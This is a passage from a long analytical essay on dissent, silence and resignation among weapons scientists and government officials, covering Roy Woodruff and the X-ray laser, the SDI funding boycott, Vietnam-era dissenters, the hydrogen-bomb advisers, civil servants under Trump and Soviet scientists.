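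All these ties lower the exit payoff in the formal game, which predicts silence once that payoff falls to zero or below. Psychologists Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988) tested similar ideas on ordinary employees in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*. They distinguished a person's investment in a job from the quality of the alternatives. Investment is whatever the person would lose by leaving, such as seniority, training that is useless elsewhere, and friends at work. They expected people to speak up more if they had large investments, because they have more to protect, or good alternatives, because they can risk a quarrel. A weapons designer typically has large investments and poor alternatives, so the two predictions conflict.

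In the first of three studies, 128 psychology students imagined having a supervisor who had started giving arbitrary instructions. An attractive job offer raised their average score for exit from 2.4 to 5.7 on a nine-point scale, but their score for voice rose only from 6.2 to 6.8. Imagining that they had worked there for two years instead of two months made no significant difference to voice.

The second study surveyed 864 union members at a large communications company by mail, and the 473 replies supported both predictions about voice. In the third, 80 students worked in a simulated newsroom where the tasks got harder and the supervisor's comments got harsher. At the end, each student chose one of four memos to send the supervisor. Of the 40 students with a well-paid alternative task, 16 asked to transfer, compared with 8 of the 40 whose alternative paid badly. But 11 students in the first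 group and 12 in the second chose the memo proposing changes.

Poor job alternatives did not reliably lead to neglect. Job satisfaction encouraged voice in the two experiments but not among the real employees. In the company survey, satisfaction, investment and alternatives together explained about a third of the variation in exit but only 8 percent of the variation in voice.

The survey coefficients can be used to estimate roughly how investment and alternatives combine. They imply that a worker whose investment is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above the mean, and whose alternatives are one standard deviation below it, would score about 0.35 standard deviations lower than average on exit but only 0.11 lower on voice. Dependence of this kind keeps people from leaving much more than it keeps them from complaining. However, "voice" in these studies included talking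 a problem over with a supervisor, which is much safer than contradicting the laboratory in Washington. The researchers also measured what people said they would do, and their model has no term for what a worker might lose by speaking up.

Rusbult and Lowery's *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues* applied the same model to a 1979 survey of federal employees and again found that people with more invested tended to speak up more and leave less. For *Predicting Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (1989), Michael Withey and William Cooper repeatedly surveyed two samples of employees. They found voice harder to predict than exit, perhaps because the success of a complaint depends on how other people respond. To them, "loyalty," which in this research means waiting patiently for things to improve, looked more like being stuck than being supportive, which brings it close to quiet compliance.

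Leaving can also take several forms. Whitford and Lee's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty with Multiple Exit Options* examines this among American federal employees, who might retire, transfer to another agency or leave government. A scientist can likewise resign from a post but stay at the laboratory, as Roy Woodruff did.

### Roy Woodruff and the X-ray laser

Woodruff led nuclear weapons design at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the University of California managed for the Department of Energy. One of his programs was the X-ray laser, a device meant to turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams that could destroy missiles. Its most influential advocates were Edward Teller, who had helped found the laboratory, and Teller's protégé Lowell Wood.

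On December 22, 1983, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that a nuclear test was in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. According to *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, Woodruff drafted a correction six days later. He wanted to call the agreement "qualitative," which implied a looser fit, and to explain that many questions about the physics remained open. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it. Batzel thought Keyworth, a physicist himself, would allow for Teller's being a "technical optimist."

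A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about Super-Excalibur, a much more powerful version that then existed mainly as theory. He told Nitze that a single laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff drafted a reply to Nitze calling such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter. Batzel told the auditors that he had no problem with the technical comments but objected to Woodruff's discussing budgets with Nitze, and wanted Woodruff to make his case in person.

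Woodruff met Nitze for about two hours in February 1985. He left nothing in writing, so Nitze had Teller's letter on file but no document from Woodruff, who ran the program. Woodruff did not write to McFarlane because he assumed that Batzel would object. That April, Wood briefed CIA director William Casey on the laser, but Woodruff could not get a meeting to give his own view.

On October 29, 1985, Woodruff asked to leave his post, but he stayed at the laboratory. The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) quotes a later grievance in which he wrote that remaining in charge would have lent his credibility to claims he thought were wrong. At his own suggestion, he moved temporarily to Z Division, a small unit that analyzed intelligence about foreign weapons. He alleged that Batzel then downgraded him to entry-level analyst and ordered that he get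 no work that would make him visible.

Woodruff's decision to give up his post but stay at the laboratory left him badly placed for a dispute, because he had lost the authority to speak for the program and still worked under the director he was accusing. He filed the grievance with the university in April 1987, nearly eighteen months after stepping down. That October, the Southern California Federation of Scientists, whose members mostly opposed SDI, made it public by releasing a copy that someone had mailed to it anonymously. Woodruff had contradicted some of the most powerful people in his field, but he had tried to do so through official channels. He confirmed that the letter was genuine and called its release "totally inappropriate."

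The Federation also released a university memo on handling the complaint. An employee relations official had suggested advising Woodruff to "perfect" the complaint in a way that made it so cumbersome and bureaucratic that it "wouldn't sell" on the television program *60 Minutes*.

Working for the university gave Woodruff some protection from Washington, but not in a quarrel with his own director. Paul Brown, who led arms control work at Livermore, described an example of this protection in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1989). After Woodruff publicly disagreed with the Reagan administration about Soviet compliance with a nuclear test treaty, the secretary of energy phoned him at 5:30 in the morning to ask how he dared. Woodruff replied that he worked for the university and could speak his mind, and by his account the secretary apologized.

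In 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington told reporters that scientists should settle such disputes inside the laboratory. By then Woodruff was running Livermore's work on verifying arms treaties. He said in *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*, in the Los Angeles Times, that he had noticed subtle attempts to keep information from him. After twenty years at the laboratory, he hoped to stay, but he had put his house up for sale in case his position became untenable.

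### Did the auditors vindicate Teller?

The auditors found that Woodruff and other managers had made statements similar to most of those he was complaining about. In January 1984, about two weeks after drafting his first correction, Woodruff told Keyworth and other officials in a memo that two of the three measurements in question were "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions." The scientists the auditors interviewed disagreed about how accurate Teller and Wood had been.

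Two earlier inquiries for the Department of Energy, by George Dacey and John Foster, had also favored the laboratory. Dacey and Foster concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken as individuals, and the officials who received the claims said they did not feel misled. Dacey thought Batzel had the right to ask Woodruff not to write, though he conceded that more documentation would have made the record more complete. Neither man was an obvious outsider, since Dacey had been president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, and Foster had been director of Livermore itself.

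GAO's findings are also limited. The auditors used the laboratory's official statements as their standard, without judging whether anyone's statements were correct, and did not examine Woodruff's grievance. They also did not check the official record for anything like the claim Woodruff had most directly rejected, about a desk-sized laser and the whole Soviet missile force. Batzel himself had told a congressional committee in 1986 that no data supported that claim. The report therefore weakens Woodruff's complaint about the first letter more than his complaint about Super-Excalibur.

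In early 1989 the report came under attack. FoundSF's *UC Berkeley*, an essay strongly critical of the university, says that five of the eight scientists interviewed claimed the auditors had misrepresented them. Representative Pete Stark asked for a retraction. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, the auditors refused, replying that some of the scientists might have changed their minds since, but that the report accurately reflected what they had said at the time. The X-ray laser never became a working weapon.

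### Critics who stayed

Woodruff had few public allies among his colleagues. José Fulco, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, knew of only "a handful" of strong dissenters among more than 2,000 technical staff. He wrote in the same issue of the American Physical Society's newsletter as Brown, and was surprised by how little the laboratories' scientists criticized SDI in public when so many others opposed it.

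Brown's article suggests that some of the criticism went through official channels. Livermore analysts had calculated that defeating a modernized Soviet force would take ten times as many space-based rockets as defeating the existing one. George Miller, Woodruff's successor, reported their work to Congress in 1987. Brown wrote that views of SDI at the laboratory varied widely and that one colleague regarded very effective defenses with "healthy skepticism." As a manager, Brown had reason to defend his employer, but Miller's testimony supports him. Staff could say that a particular system would not work well, as long as they did so in an analysis the laboratory was willing to present.

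Hugh DeWitt, a theoretical physicist at Livermore, went much further and still stayed at the laboratory. In 1979 he supported *The Progressive* magazine when the government went to court to stop it from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. In the 1980s he publicly accused the weapons laboratories of obstructing a ban on nuclear tests, and he criticized the claims made for the X-ray laser. DeWitt mostly studied the physics of dense plasmas and published this research in ordinary journals, so outsiders could judge his work. He was therefore less dependent on the laboratory's good opinion than a designer whose work was entirely secret.

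Ray Kidder, another Livermore physicist and internal critic, had help from Congress. In 1987 six members asked Livermore's director to let him study whether existing weapons would stay reliable without frequent testing. The director gave him the time and information he needed. Kidder's conclusions differed from those of the laboratory's weapons program.

DeWitt and Kidder were both openly critical despite long careers at one laboratory. But DeWitt had a reputation outside it and Kidder had political support, and most of their colleagues probably had neither.

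### Outsiders who refused the money

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the SDI organization on computing for battle management. He sent essays explaining why nobody could rely on the software, and soon published them. Programmers would have to guess what an attack would look like, they could never test the system under realistic conditions, and they would have no time to fix mistakes during a battle lasting minutes. Parnas had advised the American military for years and did not object to defense work in general. He lost a consultancy that paid $1,000 a day but kept his professorship at the University of Victoria in Canada.

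That year physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois also began collecting signatures for a pledge to refuse SDI money. In the text that the American Physical Society reproduces, the signers called the program "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised not to seek or accept its funds. They argued that taking the money would lend the program their universities' prestige and help it win support in Congress.

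The signers combined exit, in the sense of refusing to join, with voice. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out that anyone who only wanted to avoid the money could have done so silently.

The pledge spread quickly. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that it had reached more than 40 campuses by October and that a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them. By May 13, 1986, according to Physics Today, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, and the organizers counted majorities in 59 physics departments. In October 1986, the *Christian Science Monitor* reported that nearly 60 percent of the combined faculties of 20 top-ranked physics departments had signed, according to a passage quoted on a page about the UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985).

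The signers did not leave SDI short of researchers. Its office for university science had already received about 3,000 inquiries after it began recruiting in the spring of 1985. Nor did campuses impose a general ban on SDI research. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice president for research, told Physics Today that some opponents there had wanted one but backed off. He thought they had realized it would set a dangerous precedent to let political and moral considerations decide what people could study.

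Even some critics of SDI disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina had deep concerns about the program's goals but urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues over their sources of funding.

The campaign probably did more to deny the program academic respectability. MIT's president, Paul Gray, complained that SDI's promoters were trying to use universities as political instruments and insisted that research at MIT implied no endorsement, as Physics Today reported. Congress repeatedly gave SDI less than Reagan requested, but any effect of the pledge is hard to isolate because members had many other reasons to withhold money, including the program's cost and its conflict with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

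### Secure jobs or different people?

The contrast between a handful of dissenters at Livermore and majorities in 59 physics departments does not by itself show that job security made the difference, because signing the pledge usually required a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a laboratory. A professor who worked on galaxies could sign without giving up any money he was likely to receive. Others did take a risk. In The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985), Peter Meyers, an assistant professor of physics, said that the military was where the money was, and a senior colleague expected that refusing it would probably hurt individual researchers.

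Tenure can't be the whole explanation, because about 43 percent of the people who had signed by May 1986 were graduate students. They had no job security, but they had not yet committed to a specialty that only SDI would pay for. Some industrial scientists spoke out too. *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986) was signed by current and former staff of government and industrial laboratories. Its backers included Ken Thompson, who helped to create the Unix operating system, and the Nobel laureate Robert W. Wilson, both at AT&T Bell Labs. Neither man's reputation depended on missile defense. Independence from SDI may therefore have mattered more than having a permanent job.

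The two groups also differed before SDI began. *Scientists who Collaborate with the Military*, Hamblin's review of Sarah Bridger's book *Scientists at War*, describes how the Vietnam War divided scientists over military research. In Bridger's account, government work lost its appeal for many of the most gifted scientists and instead drew "loyal talent eager to work within the defense establishment." If so, many of the physicists most likely to object to SDI had chosen universities ten years or more before anyone asked them to sign a pledge, and their objections didn't come from having secure jobs.

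People may also lose their objections after joining. Fulco warned that a secretive laboratory community develops narrow norms and its members must adapt to them or leave. An anonymous ballot at Livermore, like the one Farrington Daniels held in Chicago in 1945, could have shown how many silent employees opposed SDI.

Parnas's case is a partial test of whether dependence on one employer discouraged dissent, because he had both an insider's access and a secure job outside. He had accepted defense work for years, and his professorship meant he could afford to resign. Other panel members also had university posts that left them free to object, but they disagreed with him. They stayed and concluded that suitable software was feasible if its designers planned the whole system around it.

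Selection probably explains much of the difference in how many people objected, since the gap is far larger than we would expect from dependence alone, given Rusbult and colleagues' results. Dependence seems to have had more effect on how insiders objected. Woodruff drafted letters, asked permission to send them and filed a grievance, while Parnas was free to publish.

An employee without a professorship might have to give up a livelihood to criticize SDI as freely as Parnas did. Richard Ruquist had worked on missile defense since 1966 and came to believe that a defensive system in space would be a terrible mistake. On February 28, 1987, nearly four years after Reagan announced SDI, he resigned from a major contractor on the program so that he could say so publicly. He wrote in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars* (Ruquist, 1988) that the decision had profoundly affected his family and career.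 He thought he might be the first person to leave the defense establishment to criticize the program.

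## Why did critics stay on out of patriotism or to prevent something worse?

Roy Woodruff gave up his post at Livermore because he thought staying in it would lend his credibility to claims he considered wrong. Other critics of government programs stayed because they believed leaving would do more harm. Many of them had good jobs to go to, so their cases show why people stay when they have little to lose by leaving.

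A physicist on a weapons advisory committee who loses an argument about a new bomb may keep his seat for any of three reasons. He may love his country and think a loyal citizen accepts a lawful decision instead of quarreling in front of an enemy. He may believe he can still make the program slower or less dangerous from within. Or he may like being close to power and use patriotism or prudence as an excuse.

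A critic's later conduct offers some clues about why he stayed. If he stayed out of patriotism, he will probably remain discreet after he leaves. If he stayed to moderate the policy, he should keep arguing in private and leave once it is clear that nobody is listening. If he stayed for his career, he will avoid any argument that could lose him his seat and find new reasons to stay after his influence has gone.

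Charles Frankel, a philosopher and assistant secretary of state, left the government in 1967 believing that Secretary of State Dean Rusk was wrong about the Vietnam War. According to The Press' *Official Resigns in Dismay* (1967), he would not discuss his reasons but insisted, "I am not marching out in protest." He did not want to discourage other academics from serving their country. Frankel no longer had a post to protect, so patriotism explains his silence better than ambition, though he may have hoped to return.

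Motives are harder to separate in the case of Robert Bork, the third-ranking official in the Justice Department in 1973. President Nixon wanted the department to dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. The attorney general and his deputy refused and lost their jobs. Bork dismissed Cox and stayed. He told Congress that another departure would have crippled the department, and that both men had advised him to remain. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, defends the decision because Bork kept the prosecutor's staff at work and appointed a successor to Cox. But Bork wrote in a memoir published after his death that Nixon promised him the next vacant Supreme Court seat after the dismissal. The promise therefore can't explain the dismissal, but it shows that staying to prevent something worse can also help a person's career.

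### Dissenters over Vietnam

In chapter 8 of his book, Hirschman puzzled over the "extreme reluctance" of American officials to resign in protest, because Americans otherwise admired exit. Their ancestors had left Europe, settlers had moved west, and successful people moved to better neighborhoods. He thought this same history explained the officials' reluctance. Immigrants who had given up a homeland needed to believe that their new country was the best in the world, which made leaving it unthinkable. An official might feel much the same about breaking with its government.

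Citizens are slow to criticize their country but then do so forcefully, because they want it to live up to its image. Hirschman expected the same pattern in any group that is difficult or expensive to join. Most officials who doubted the Vietnam War held back their criticism and never reached the forceful stage. Hirschman took much of his evidence about them from James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966.

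In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) described what he called the domestication of dissenters. When Under Secretary of State George Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to make his case. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for what was right, the others felt that they had given him a fair hearing, and the escalation continued. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed being his own boss's "favorite dove."

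Hirschman argued that this weakened the critics because once everyone knows what a dissenter will say, they can discount it before he speaks. The dissenter is allowed to speak freely only because he has agreed to remain on the team, so he has given up the threat of resigning. Ball was in the same weak position as the trapped physicist in the formal game. He risked little by speaking and could enjoy it for its own sake, but his colleagues had little reason to fear that he would leave.

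The number of American troops in Vietnam rose from about 23,000 at the end of 1964 to about 385,000 at the end of 1966. Ball had lost the argument by the time he left in the autumn of 1966, but the increase doesn't prove that he had no effect. Thomson thought it possible that matters would have deteriorated faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

Thomson's other explanation was the "effectiveness trap." An official's most valuable asset is a reputation for getting things done, and colleagues might whisper that he is losing his effectiveness if he objects too often. He therefore gives way on one issue to keep his influence for the next. This is sensible on any one occasion, but if he always expects a more important issue later, he never uses that influence. His motive is also almost impossible to tell apart from ambition, since a careerist would give way on the same occasions.

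Critics stayed on for reasons that had little to do with money. Some of the officials Thomson watched were rich, famous and sure of their place in history, but they still kept quiet for fear of losing their connection with power. He also thought that American officials resigned less readily than British ministers because they had no seats in the legislature to keep if they left office.

Doubters who stayed could help the policy they disliked, because their superiors considered them the best people to soothe critics outside the government. One of Thomson's doubting colleagues spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations, drafting replies to prominent opponents of the war and meeting delegations of Quakers and clergymen. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. An official who asks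 how much harm his leaving would cause should also count the harm he does by making the policy look more reasonable while he stays.

Thomson was describing people he knew, from memory and during a bitter public argument about the war. He could not measure how many officials had doubts. But he included himself among those the system had flattered and used, which makes his account more believable than a simple accusation.

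Hirschman conceded in chapter 7 of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that some insiders should stay. When a government can inflict a public evil as large as nuclear war, it may be useful to have a few enlightened people still inside and influential when a crisis comes. He called their failure to resign "spinelessness" but thought it could be useful if they found the courage to speak at the decisive moment. He also thought governments were more likely to have too many such people than too few. That courage is also hard to find, because years of giving way are poor preparation for a confrontation.

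### The hydrogen-bomb advisers

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super." The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought such an effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. The bomb might be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and designers could make it larger still by adding more deuterium, a cheap fuel. None of the eight members present supported the proposal.

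The committee members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that the United States should never produce it. They feared it might become "a weapon of genocide," and argued that American atomic bombs could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but would have made the American commitment depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge against developing it, and thought that existing instruments could probably detect a test that broke the pledge.

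In the same report, the committee asked for more fissionable material and more atomic weapons for battlefield use, so its members did not oppose all nuclear weapons. They also wanted enough about the Super declassified to make a public statement, but they left that decision to the government.

The commissioners told Truman in a report that they could not settle the question themselves (reproduced in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). The advisers met again in early December and stood by their advice. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that he had directed the Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb.

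Oppenheimer and Conant both considered resigning. Secretary of State Dean Acheson urged them not to, and asked them to make no public statement, because a quarrel would damage the national interest. They stayed until their terms ended in the summer of 1952. Acheson's appeal to patriotism seems to have persuaded them. Neither man needed the position for his livelihood, because both ran academic institutions and the committee met only a few times a year. In his 1954 reply to the security charges, Oppenheimer wrote that the committee never reopened the question after Truman's decision and tried to carry out the policy.

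Staying gave Oppenheimer two later chances to influence the program. In 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design for the hydrogen bomb, and in June Oppenheimer chaired a meeting in Princeton that supported it. He explained at his security hearing that the design was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue about it. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes his change of mind largely to his belief that the Soviets would inevitably build a hydrogen bomb. The two reasons are compatible, and both led him to help a program he had once opposed.

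In 1952 Oppenheimer chaired a State Department panel on disarmament. Its members suggested postponing the first full test so that the government could seek a Soviet agreement not to conduct such tests. If the program had a decisive moment after 1950, this was probably it, and the insiders did speak, which met Hirschman's condition. Officials rejected the postponement, and the United States tested the device on November 1.

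Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's opposition had been basically correct. His conclusion does not show that the committee influenced policy. The government did expand its production of atomic bombs, as the committee had recommended, but the armed forces wanted this too.

Resigning publicly might have achieved no more. Secrecy law would have limited what Oppenheimer and Conant could say, and two days after Truman's announcement British police arrested the spy Klaus Fuchs. Still, if two such famous scientists had resigned, the public would have learned that the government's own experts opposed the bomb, which most people otherwise had no way of knowing.

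Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, first had to decide whether to join the hydrogen bomb program. Teller invited him in October 1949. Bethe was tempted, but he refused after talking with friends about what a war with such weapons would leave behind. In February 1950 he and eleven other physicists publicly asked the United States to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. That spring, the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* cut parts of his article and destroy 3,000 copies already printed.

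Bethe changed his mind after the Korean War began in June 1950. In a 1968 interview he said that the Cold War had looked as if it might turn hot, that somebody else would do the work if he did not, and that at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. He said he sometimes wished he were "a more consistent idealist." He also recalled hoping at first to prove the bomb impossible. The new design ended that hope, and he went on to do important calculations for the bomb.

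His reasons depend on different assumptions. If other physicists could easily replace him, then refusing would not have slowed the bomb much. But he could restrain the program only if he was hard to replace as an advocate of disarmament. He may have been easy to replace as a physicist and hard to replace as an advocate, since calculating and arguing are different skills. His later career gives the argument some support. In 1958 he led a government panel on detecting nuclear tests, and he helped prepare the way for the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground tests. His experience as a designer gave him authority with people who distrusted the ban.

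He may not have needed that experience, though. Rabi, who did not join the design work at Los Alamos, also kept his access to the government, and in 1957 he urged President Eisenhower to consider a test ban. Rabi's example suggests scientists could remain influential as advisers without helping to build the weapon they opposed.

### What a protest resignation cost

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior American and British officials who had resigned during the twentieth century. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official criticized the government in a "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" way between six months before resigning and two years after. Shapiro gives their main figures.

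| Country and type of resignation | Share of that country's resignations | Later regained an equal or higher post |
|---|---|---|
| United States, in protest | 8.7% | 3% |
| United States, quiet | 91.3% | 20% |
| Britain, in protest | 53.8% | 45.2% |
| Britain, quiet | 46.2% | 41.7% |

Of the American protesters, 11.8 percent returned to government in any job, compared with 35.8 percent of those who left quietly. The protesters' rate is consistent with a group of just 34, of whom four returned and one regained an equally senior post. At the quiet resigners' rate, about 12 would have returned. The American difference is therefore large even though the group was small, while the British difference is too small to show that protest helped anyone.

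Weisband and Franck attributed the contrast to Parliament, where a British minister who resigns keeps a seat and can still make speeches and rebuild a career. They proposed a constitutional amendment requiring presidents to fill the cabinet with members of Congress, who would keep their seats while serving in it.

Shapiro objected that the figures are weak evidence of motives. A quiet resigner might have been tired of Washington, and a protester might not have wanted to return. Ambitious officials don't always stay silent either, since many protesters were aspiring presidents. He also defended Dean Acheson's quiet departure from the Roosevelt administration in 1933 over economic policy. Acheson made his disagreement clear to the president but thought he had no right to cripple an elected leader's policy with a sensational public debate. Weisband and Franck's definition doesn't distinguish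 this silence on principle from silence for the sake of a future job.

The 8.7 percent is also not the share of objectors who protested, because it leaves out everyone who objected and stayed and includes people who left for reasons unrelated to policy. Applying it to scientists is riskier still. A cabinet member expects to leave within a few years, often wants another government post and can usually criticize a war without describing secret equipment. A weapons physicist may have expected to work at one laboratory for life, and depends more on keeping a clearance than on political prospects. The count shows that public protest had serious consequences for senior American officials, but it doesn't measure how often laboratory scientists protested.

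Protest has not always been so rare. The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017) recalls a series of public resignations by American diplomats in their thirties, beginning with George Kenney, who left in 1992 over policy toward the wars in Yugoslavia. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the watchdog group CREW, listed 72 officials who had publicly resigned in the months after President Trump's second term began in 2025. CREW counted people whom the administration had asked to do something they considered illegal or contrary to their oath. At least 19 had spent ten years or more at their agencies. CREW covers a wider range of officials than Weisband and Franck did, so the totals are not comparable, but 72 is a lot of people to accept consequences that so few senior officials had accepted before.

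### The loyalty trap

Vietnam and the hydrogen bomb left a record of prominent dissenters, but interviews with less famous officials can also reveal objections that never became public. For *Walking the Moral Tightrope* (2023), the sociologists Jaime Kucinskas and Yvonne Zylan conducted 127 interviews with middle- and high-ranking career civil servants during Trump's first term, in three waves between March 2017 and March 2020. Most interviewees disliked the administration, and most largely complied with it.

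Kucinskas said on the Niskanen Center podcast *How Bureaucrats Deal with Political Chaos Above* that the interviews covered 77 people, including a comparison group of 11 who had worked for earlier administrations. Only about five had resisted openly. Yet in *Civil servant exodus*, Kucinskas and Zylan report that around 80 percent of the interviewees felt their own values or professional standards conflicted with what their leaders expected. They call this a "loyalty trap", in which whatever officials do will betray someone or something they owe loyalty to. Over a quarter eventually left the government.

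About 62 of the 77 people interviewed (80 percent) felt the conflict. If the five open resisters and the roughly 20 who left were all among them, about 37 people, or nearly half of those interviewed, felt torn but quietly complied. The true figure is probably lower, because feeling torn is not quite the same as objecting to one's orders, and some of those who stayed had asked awkward questions, which is a form of voice. Others found small ways around their orders, such as describing climate work without using the words "climate change."

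The sample was also unusual. Kucinskas's teams collected 391 surveys at protest marches for science and climate action, but only 12 respondents said they were federal civil servants willing to be interviewed, and seven of them gave interviews. She and Zylan found most of the other interviewees through professional contacts. None of the interviewees identified as Republican. The sample therefore probably overstates how many civil servants were unhappy, which makes it more striking that so few resisted openly. But committed resisters may have avoided researchers they did not know.

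In the Blog of the APA's *Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency under Trump* (2025), Kucinskas writes that some interviewees felt unable to leave because they had student loans, were close to retirement or needed secure work with hours that suited their families. Others had learned that objecting was useless. When a senior official at the Environmental Protection Agency raised ethical questions about her superiors' requests, they transferred some of her authority to somebody more willing to sign. "Mostly we held our nose and signed," she said of her office. A manager in international affairs had watched colleagues argue with a political appointee and end up on his "bad list," so she stopped trying.

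Some people complied out of duty rather than fear. A State Department employee told Kucinskas and Zylan in 2018 that the voters had chosen the president, and that the job was to carry out his foreign policy, whatever one's private moral doubts. This is close to Acheson's view in 1933. A conscientious person could defend this reason for staying, which makes it harder to treat silence as a failure of courage. Amanda Rutherford, a political scientist interviewed on the same podcast, suggested that many civil servants are also used to changes of government and expect an unwelcome one to last four or eight years. Scientists have less reason to wait for a change of government when successive governments support the same weapon.

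Officials who had lost hope of influencing their agencies became readier to leave, as Hirschman would expect when voice fails. But his view that loyalty delays exit is too simple for these officials, who were loyal to the Constitution, their agencies, their professions and the public. A demand for personal loyalty to the president brought these loyalties into conflict. Kucinskas and Zylan cite Elizabeth Hoffman's study of a worker-owned food distributor, whose staff were strongly committed to the company but talked about leaving over grievances more often than employees of a conventional company did. People who believe in an organization's purpose may feel betrayed when it abandons that purpose, and their loyalty can then hasten their exit.

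The few open dissenters were also loyal, and they generally had support. One lawyer, protected by a Republican appointee several levels above her, told political appointees that a plan was illegal and got into shouting matches with them. Others had sympathetic colleagues, mentors outside the office and an active life in their communities. Kucinskas and Silveira (2025), in *Ethical transgressions and moral courage in bureaucracies under pressure*, compared 79 American civil servants with 82 Brazilians who had worked under President Jair Bolsonaro. Supportive professional cultures and strong networks encouraged principled dissent in both countries, but the Brazilians acted more collectively and visibly, while the Americans tended to act alone and more cautiously. Compartmentalization would make such support harder for a weapons scientist to find.

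## What did scientists do where the state punished leaving itself?

American officials who objected to a policy could always resign, even if it ended their government careers. Many scientists in the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's Iraq could not, and they risked losing their livelihood or freedom if they tried to leave. Their cases should therefore help settle whether people who cannot leave complain hardest, as Hirschman expected, or keep silent, as Clark, Golder and Golder's game-theoretic model predicts.

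Dictatorships usually punish speaking as well as leaving. Gehlbach's model also predicts silence when speaking is dangerous enough, so we can't tell from a quiet laboratory who is right. We learn more from trapped people for whom speaking had become less dangerous, because they were famous, had already lost their jobs, or lived to see the state weaken.

### Closed cities and exit visas

The Soviet Union designed its nuclear weapons in closed cities that it left off public maps. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of its hydrogen bomb, worked for nearly twenty years in one of them, Arzamas-16. Fences and guards surrounded the city, and nobody could enter or leave without a pass. In the early years many residents could not leave even for a holiday. The state compensated them with good pay and well-stocked shops. By the end of the Soviet period, about 600,000 people lived or worked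 in the nuclear cities.

The state still controlled scientists after they quit secret jobs. Anyone who wanted to emigrate needed an exit visa, and applying usually meant asking an employer for a reference. The employer therefore learned of the plan before the applicant had permission to go, which made silent exit nearly impossible. Many applicants lost their jobs, which exposed them to prosecution for "parasitism," the offense of living without work.

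Officials often refused people permission to emigrate because they had once known state secrets, and this restriction had no dependable time limit. Vladimir Slepak, a radio engineer, applied in 1970 and got out in 1987, when any secrets he had known were at least seventeen years old. The restriction could also keep a scientist's family in the country. It gave anyone thinking of emigrating a good reason to avoid secret work from the start, so people who had never wanted to leave were probably overrepresented in the secret programs.

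Many refuseniks, as people denied permission to emigrate came to be called, protested loudly. They signed appeals, talked to foreign reporters and ran scientific seminars in their apartments. Slepak joined the Moscow Helsinki Group, which documented human rights abuses, and served a term of exile in Siberia after he and his wife hung a banner from their balcony asking to join their son in Israel.

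Refuseniks who had lost their jobs could no longer be threatened with dismissal, so they risked less by complaining again than a physicist at Arzamas-16 would have. Their protest is therefore weaker support for Hirschman than it seems. The full-information game can't explain it, because in that game trapped people stay silent however little they risk by speaking. Gehlbach's model can explain it, and so can Hirschman's later idea that protest is worth something in itself.

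The scientists who applied to leave were unusual because they had already shown that they would take a serious risk, and because they had sympathizers abroad who could put pressure on Moscow. Engineers who felt just as strongly but never applied are missing from this evidence.

### What Sakharov's rank bought him

Sakharov became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences at 32 and received the title Hero of Socialist Labor three times. He thought his country needed the hydrogen bomb to balance the American one, and his early objections concerned testing.

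Most of what we know about Sakharov's objections comes from his memoirs. After a successful test in 1955, he proposed a toast to the hope that Soviet bombs would always explode over test ranges and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the senior officer present, replied with a coarse joke whose point was that scientists should make the weapons and let others aim them. In 1958 Sakharov published an estimate that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill about 10,000 people around the world over thousands of years, mostly through radioactive carbon. The government approved publication because it was then campaigning against American tests.

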